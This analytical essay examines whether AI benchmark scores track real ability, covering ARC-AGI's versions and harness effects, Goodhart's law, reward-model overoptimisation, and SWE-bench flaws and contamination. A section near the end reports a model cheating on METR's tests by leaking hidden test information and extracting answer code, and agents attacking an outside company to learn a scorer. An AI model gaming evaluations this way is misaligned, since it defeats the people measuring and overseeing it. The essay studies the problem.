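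As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate the score exactly, and it depends on a choice of weights, which in this case are the values given to each task. Chollet accepts this and rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of one absolute scale. He argues that, for now, researchers can meaningfully assess intelligence only on tasks relevant to humans.

In practice, the definition has mainly supplied rules for designing tests. Neither the system nor its developers should know the test tasks beforehand. The designers should list the prior knowledge that the test assumes, and developers should not be able to generate unlimited practice material.

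### What an ARC task looks like

The tasks in ARC-AGI-1 are puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. The test-taker sees about three example pairs of input and output grids and has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output. It then gets a new input and must produce the complete output, including its height and width. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong. In *The biggest mistake in AI research*, a critical essay on the series, Hackett describes a task whose rule is to copy the pink squares and add a yellow one wherever it would turn an L-shape into a two-by-two block.

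The puzzles contain no words and no pictures of real things. They assume only "core knowledge", which, according to one theory in psychology, people have from birth or acquire very early. It includes simple geometry and the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small quantities can be counted and compared. Chollet made 1,000 tasks, mostly by hand, and kept 200 of them private. Each task could be solved by at least one of three people with high IQs.

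Chollet acknowledged that nobody had tested whether a good ARC score predicts success at anything else, and he warned that ARC's tasks might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He called his claims for the test "highly speculative" and compared them with the mistaken hope in the 1970s that progress in computer chess would lead to broad cognitive abilities.

### How the first two versions fell

AI systems took five years to score highly on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical paper on the newest version, reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a system adjusts its model on the examples in each puzzle before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on a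 separate set of tasks that ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used more complex rules, often with several steps to apply in order. A typical task takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The best verified score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. Claude Opus 5, released that July, scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

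ARC Prize sees part of this rise as a success for its benchmark, which it believes detected a real change in ability. Language models that answer without working through intermediate steps still do badly on ARC-AGI-1, however much text they have trained on. Scores rose sharply only with reasoning models, which later proved useful for programming.

However, ARC Prize also believes that developers, deliberately or not, have overfitted their models to both versions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this can work. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, few of the private tasks will be very different from something in the training data. Chollet had wanted to rule out this kind of practice and expected handmade puzzles to help, but language models made them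 easy to imitate. The puzzles also have exact answers, so solutions are easy to check, as Wei's law requires of a good training target.

ARC Prize's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as numbers, and the instructions didn't mention ARC or the colour each number stands for. But in its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training. It doesn't show that the model had seen the private tasks, or how much of its score depended on practice.

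Small specialised systems are clearer evidence that practice can raise the score without general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model trained only on ARC data, with 75 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. By the company's own figures, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, and training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. It solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. A model like this has no use outside such puzzles, so a score of 76% on ARC-AGI-1 cannot by itself establish general ability. But the leading commercial models score above 90% on both versions and can do many other things, so the small model's result does not show that they also achieved their scores without general ability.

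### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with small video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had announced this as the first major change of format since 2019. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing happens between moves. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to explore, work out how the game works, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

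ARC Prize took more precautions against preparation this time. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the private ones are harder and mostly work in different ways. To check that two games were distinct, the designers asked whether one program could solve both in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. They also rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

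The score measures how many actions a system needs compared with people playing for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A system that finishes only the first three levels, taking twice the baseline number of actions on each, therefore scores 0.25 × 6/15, or 10%, for the game. A system that makes real progress can still get a low score if it plays inefficiently.

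ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The human baseline was at first the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported, but soon after the launch ARC Prize changed it to close to the median of those who finished the level.

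ARC Prize's main results come from the semi-private games, a set of 55 that it uses to test commercial models. With ARC Prize's own software, the successive records included these:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

GPT-5.5, released about three months before GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.43%. In July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. A model did so in September, if one accepts GPT-6 Astra's second result of 99.9%.

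### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

The two results for GPT-6 Astra come from different harnesses, and the harness affects what the model remembers between moves. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize gave all models the same short instruction and no tools, because it wanted to score the models rather than the skill of engineers who had built software for these particular games.

ARC Prize based this policy partly on a trial with researchers at Duke University, who built a harness while working with three public games. Outside those three, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concludes that gains from specially engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games, but the trial suggests that they carry over to some and not to others.

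In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official harness disadvantaged its models. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out much of the game again each turn. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

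Chollet accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own methods of retaining reasoning and compacting long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

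| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model did better at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. On runs where the model solved a game under both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) with the adapter. This is probably because the model spends much of its effort under the Standard harness recovering what it had already worked out.

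Both scores therefore describe a model together with some form of memory. The adapter is closer to the conditions of the human test in one respect, because people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. It contains no hints about the games, so 99.9% is a fair result for the system that OpenAI's customers can use. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, since every model gets the same interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should need nothing more than this harness. It now publishes both results.

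Some reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet made this comparison too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like figures. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when run with a harness from Nvidia. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the score rose although the model stayed the same.

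### Saturation and the claim of general intelligence

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI presented the 99.9% score as the ceiling of a saturated test. That is correct for the adapter, where almost no room remains to distinguish a better model, but the best score on the Standard harness is 37 points short of full marks.

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a statement that OpenAI published with the launch. With the adapter and maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

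Yet ARC Prize writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and points out that it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove general intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 55 games of one type are a small sample of human skills. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

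### Better learning or better preparation

One explanation for the rising scores is that systems have become better at learning unfamiliar tasks. The strongest evidence is that the games used for the main results were private and deliberately different from the public ones. Recordings of play also show what looks like learning. GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own compact notation, tracking where objects were and which actions to take in which order. When researchers let it run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, then added separate programs to handle combat and guards that moved as it encountered them.

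The other possible explanation is that Claude Opus 5 was trained on similar games. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and could have targeted the skills the test requires without seeing any private game. Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, provides a partial check. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with two other models, and improved far less over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Claude Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, although the results can't establish what data Anthropic used.

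GPT-6 Astra's results on other tests were also uneven. TNW reports that it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index in early September, the same as its predecessor, although its ARC-AGI-3 score on the Standard harness was eight times as high. Artificial Analysis replaced some of the index's tests the next day, so the tie may partly reflect weaknesses in the older version of the index. Still, a large improvement in general learning ought to have raised its scores on more tests.

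The two explanations are compatible. A model that has practised on many different games may have learned how to explore and test ideas, which would help with games it has never seen. The open question is how different a new task can be before the benefit disappears.

### Efficiency that the scores leave out

Chollet's definition would settle this question if anyone could compute it, because it divides by priors plus experience. None of the published scores divides by them. Hackett points out that the competitions of 2024 and 2025 ranked entries only by the share of tasks they solved. Limits on computing power encouraged efficiency indirectly, but the 2025 winner, a team from Nvidia, succeeded by producing more and better artificial training puzzles. Hackett argues that its system was probably less intelligent, by Chollet's definition, than the 2024 winner's.

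ARC Prize's public ranking also shows what each system costs to run, which its *Leaderboard* describes as "a key measure of efficiency". High running costs can reveal brute force. By Hackett's figures, o3's score of 87.5% cost $456,000 for 100 puzzles at retail prices, or $4,560 each. But cost per task doesn't include training. A model that has practised on millions of puzzles may need less computation for the next one, so a falling cost can be a sign of more preparation.

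Costs are also difficult to compare between people and machines. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses, which makes the model roughly 27 times as expensive. If the human cost is instead only the electricity a brain would use, at 0.067 cents per game, the model is about 500,000 times as expensive. Neither ratio measures how much information the model or the person needed to learn.

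Counting actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, comes closer to what Chollet proposed, because it measures how much experience of a game a player needs. It still leaves out priors, so earlier practice on similar games does not count against a system. Chollet wrote in his 2019 guidelines that such a test should not be used for AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Models trained on much of the internet have more than the core knowledge these tests assume, so by that rule their results are not direct measurements of intelligence.

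Systems that stay closer to the rule score much lower. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that searches for short rules, guided by built-in core knowledge. The program solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per task. The best commercial models solve about seven times that share of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but nobody knows which system would score higher under Chollet's formula.

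Hackett thinks the problem has no solution. A test with wholly unknown tasks would be a sound measure, but developers would have too little information to build a system that could pass it. Any information that lets them guess the tasks also lets them prepare a system that passes without being intelligent. Hackett concludes that ARC is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target.

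The dilemma is real, but a matter of degree. Even though developers knew the format of ARC-AGI-3 and had 25 examples, they still had to build systems that could handle private games with different rules. Passing such a test is better evidence of general ability than passing one whose tasks closely resemble the practice material. The evidence weakens as developers learn more about the format, and they are learning faster. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before a model approached 90%, ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months if the adapter result counts.

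ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Tasks with no fixed goal would be harder to prepare for, but also harder to score, because they would have no exact answer or known number of moves.

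## What happens to a score once it is optimised

Goodhart's law, which Hackett applied to ARC-AGI, began as a remark about monetary policy. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers try to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

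If the law held without exception, the fourth premise, that ability rises with the score, would be false for every benchmark that developers care about. But neither wording specifies how much value a measure loses or how quickly, which depends on why the score and the ability diverge.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

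The regressional form comes from noise. A high score partly reflects luck, so anyone who selects for the score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, when height is only loosely related to skill. Selecting for luck probably explains why the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored about seven points lower on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks used to select it.

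In the extremal form, the score tracks ability over the usual range, but optimisation pushes the system outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that may read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. A benchmark with errors in a tenth of its answer key has a similar problem. A model that goes from 30% to 80% has probably learned to solve more problems, but a model can get from 90% to 100% only by reproducing the errors.

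The causal form arises when a developer changes the score without changing the ability that used to go with it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who drills pupils in test-taking. Scores on two related tests rise, but each becomes a poorer guide to the other. The equivalent for a language model might be training on thousands of multiple-choice questions in the format of MMLU. An extreme case is a teacher who alters the grades, which is much like a model memorising the answer key.

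The adversarial form requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In AI testing, the second party may be a company that publishes only its most flattering results, or the model itself if it tampers with the scoring.

These mechanisms call for different remedies. Adding questions reduces noise, for example, but does nothing about a model that has seen the answers.

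### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a system's score is its ability plus noise, where the two are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If a system scores *s* points above average, its expected ability above average is

*s* × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. If ability and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a system picked for a score 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points above average in ability. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of ability, the expected figure is 3.2 points. If it has three times the variance, the figure is 1 point.

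The fraction stays the same however high the score is. In the equal-variance case, a system that scores 8 points above average is expected to be 4 points above average in ability. Noise of this kind therefore makes scores exaggerate progress, but selecting for higher scores still raises expected ability. A developer who knows the fraction can correct for the exaggeration by shrinking every score towards the average.

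With a normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare. Noise is heavy-tailed if very large errors are much more common than that, and a system with an outstanding score is then more likely to owe it to one huge error than to outstanding ability. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 1, and every score equals ability exactly, except that one system in 1,000 has seen leaked answers and scores 10 points too high. A developer who keeps only the systems above some score gets these results:

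| Minimum score, relative to average | Share of selected systems with leaked answers | Average ability of selected systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.1 |

Raising the minimum from 2 to 4 removes nearly all the benefit of selection. The errors in this example never exceed 10 points, so they are not strictly heavy-tailed, but over this range they have the same effect as heavy-tailed errors.

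*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves in general that if the errors are independent of ability and heavy-tailed, and ability has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected ability of the selected systems falls back to the population average as the minimum score rises. If the errors are instead light-tailed and ability has no upper limit, expected ability keeps rising.

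The correlation between score and ability among top scorers can become negative when errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be in this case. If the overall correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting less than about the top half may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

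Both of these results assume that the size of the errors is unrelated to ability. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. It finds that when goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the measure becomes less and less informative among top scorers but the goal keeps rising, which it calls a benign effect. It also constructs a case in which the largest errors tend to occur with the lowest values of the goal, so selection drives the goal towards its minimum. Something like this could happen to a benchmark if the developers of the weakest models had the most reason to train on leaked answers.

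Nobody has measured the tails of benchmark errors well enough to know which case applies. Kwa and colleagues examined two learned scoring models and found that rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. Percentage scores are capped, which helps, but leading models often differ by only a few points, so an error of that size can change which one a developer keeps.

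### The overoptimisation curve

Direct evidence requires an experiment that optimises a measure and tracks the real goal throughout. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports such an experiment, conducted at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family. It studies training from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers then optimise a language model for the reward model's score. That score is a proxy for human judgement, just as a benchmark score is a proxy for ability.

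Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The experiment had three steps:

1. The gold model compared pairs of answers, which produced 100,000 labelled comparisons.
2. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. They served as the proxies.
3. The team optimised a language model against each proxy and had the gold model score the results.

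They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

True quality, as the gold model scored it, first rose and then fell, even as the proxy's score went on rising. The fitted curves are

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

*R* is the gain in true quality. *d* is the distance from the original model, defined as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *α* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *β* sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it.

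With illustrative values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, taking the best of 10 answers improves quality by 0.90, the best of 1,000 by 1.25, and the best of 60,000 by only 1.16. The gain falls to zero at twice the distance of its peak on the best-of-*n* curve, and at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak on the reinforcement learning curve.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise noticeably more, although the team compared only two sizes.

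Ordinary regressional noise cannot produce a decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal form, in which the language model moves towards answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it helps.

The experiment supports the fourth premise for moderate optimisation and contradicts it for heavy optimisation. A developer who saw only the proxy's score could not tell when to stop. The main weakness of the evidence is that the gold standard was a model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between that model's scores and what people want.

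Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of labelled comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true quality they could reach grew roughly as √(log *M*).

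That growth is very slow. Multiplying the data by 500, from the smallest amount to the largest, increases √(log *M*) by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. A curve based on log *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, but one proportional to *M* reached only 57.1%. The theory behind the formula implies that the safe amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the data. Developers can make a learned measure more robust by collecting more judgements, but each improvement takes far more of them than the last.

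These experiments all concern measures that a model has learned from examples. The most widely used coding benchmark shows that the same problem affects software tests and answer keys, even though they don't depend on predicting what people prefer.

### SWE-bench

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a real fault that the project's programmers had already fixed. The model receives a description of the fault and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write a repair. It succeeds if the repaired code passes two sets of hidden tests, one for the fault and one to check that everything else still works. In the original study, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

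Some of the tasks were unfair because their tests rejected good fixes or their descriptions left out something essential. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became a standard part of announcements of new models. By February 2026, the top score had reached 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in the previous six months.

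That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only a particular way of writing the repair. For example, one task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description. Another 18.8% had tests for features that were not in the description.

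The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which o3 had found hard. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% was already close to that limit.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test material in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their original fixes. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

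Contamination worsened the effect of the faulty tests. A model will normally fail a test that requires an unmentioned function name, but it can pass if it has memorised the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. One of them required a setting that the task description omitted, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes. Near the top of the scale, further gains therefore reflected exposure to the benchmark more than skill at repairing software. This is extremal Goodhart, because the score had tracked coding ability much better at lower levels. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

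The best score on the successor's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, which had lasted only a few months, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher had identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had identified 249.

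The best score is hard to explain if the benchmark is that faulty. The engineers judged 482 tasks sound, but a score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 105 must have been on tasks they judged broken. Some of those tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Weak tests were the engineers' most common verdict on 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with other faults. Either the models guessed or remembered requirements missing from the instructions, or the engineers called too many tasks broken. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

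OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks the industry uses, but the first audit counts against its own model as well as its competitors'. The audits show that a score can lose much of its meaning in the range where developers compare their newest models, even with automatic checking and several rounds of expert review. They don't imply that the rise in coding scores was mostly false, since passing the faulty tasks could not by itself have raised scores from 2% to 80%.

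### Practising for the test

Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark without leaked answers. Kirk points out in *Benchmarks Are Bad* that the tasks, format and scoring rule of SWE-bench are visible, so companies can train models and build software around them. Kirk regards this as ordinary engineering in most cases. If the benchmark resembles real work, practice for it also improves the product.

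Practice on similar questions distorts comparisons when some developers do more of it than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models released after November 2023 scored higher on MMLU and on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. When they gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

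Much of the newer models' lead therefore probably came from greater familiarity with this kind of question, whether or not their developers intended it. This is a causal form of Goodhart's law, and a search for leaked answers would not have found it. The result applies only to the two benchmarks and the models tested, and the newer models may still have been better in other ways.

A company can also raise its published score without training anything. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

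If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that submits one version gets no such advantage. In practice the versions differ, so some of the winner's lead may be real. The noise is regressional, but the practice is also adversarial, because the advantage goes to companies that can test the most versions and hide the lower scores. Singh and colleagues also estimated that extra training data from the Arena could more than double a model's win rate on Arena-style questions. The operators of the ranking disputed parts of the analysis.

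### Models that exploit the scorer

Gao and colleagues left the adversarial form out of their 2022 experiment because their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Newer models can. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

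The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap is about a year and a half of progress.

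None of the three rules recovers the model's real ability. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. Based on other benchmark results and the general trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

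Better detection would help but also make a low rate of cheating harder to interpret. METR warns that if future models show far fewer signs of misconduct, they may have learned to avoid being caught. It also found that agents being tested in July 2026 attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked.

### New test sets and stable rankings

The usual remedy is to change the test before developers have optimised for it too thoroughly. Gao and colleagues calculated that, in their setting, collecting fresh human judgements and retraining the proxy *k* times during a run of reinforcement learning should raise the final quality by *βd* log *k*. Refreshing the measure offsets some of the damage from overoptimisation but does not remove ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which rests on simplifying assumptions.

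Hidden tests prevent a model from memorising answers, but developers can still train it on similar tasks. ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two tests, even though the scored tasks were private. Writing tasks from scratch is safer than collecting them from public websites, and OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. This grading is much slower than running software tests and costs more, which makes the score harder to optimise.

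*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) raises the more fundamental objection that any fixed benchmark samples a fixed set of conditions, so even a perfect score cannot show how a system will perform when conditions change. This is logically correct, but whether scores hold up on new data is an empirical question, and the best-known evidence is more encouraging than Goodhart's law might suggest.

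In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had been optimising for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new version of ImageNet, and by 3 to 15 on the new version of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. The old scores had overstated how accurately the models would classify new images, even images collected in much the same way.

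The order of the models, however, stayed almost the same. Each additional point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to slightly more than one additional point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, the most recent models should have lost the most points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that years of reusing the same test had done little harm.

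Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the research on training for the test task, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings are the part of a benchmark result most likely to hold elsewhere. For *ImageNot* (2024), Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built an image collection as large as ImageNet but deliberately different in content. When they trained well-known model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

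This supports using benchmarks to select models, which only requires ranking them correctly. A developer can still pick the better model even though the real gain may be smaller than the score suggests. But in the image studies, every model had learned from the same training data, so no team had an advantage in preparation. Developers of language models choose their own data, and the extra-training experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt shows how much those choices can affect a comparison.

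Rankings also become unreliable when a model exploits the scorer. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a time horizon of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

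## Whether gains on measured tasks carry over to unmeasured ones

A score can rise without leaked answers or cheating while general ability stays the same. A model that has become better at competition mathematics may be no better at drafting a contract. The fourth premise, that ability rises with the score, therefore also requires transfer, meaning that training on some tasks improves performance on others that the developer neither trained nor selected for.

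### Deep and contingent worlds

In the analysis that identified "Claudiness", Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would rise together. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities.

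In the history of AI, gains on a measured task have sometimes been confined to that task and sometimes carried over to others. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised programs on many language tasks at once.

Models should improve at a task that nobody has worked on in a deep world, but not in a contingent one. Epoch AI suggests testing this by finding an unusual benchmark that models cannot have seen and checking whether its scores follow the general trend. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the sample.

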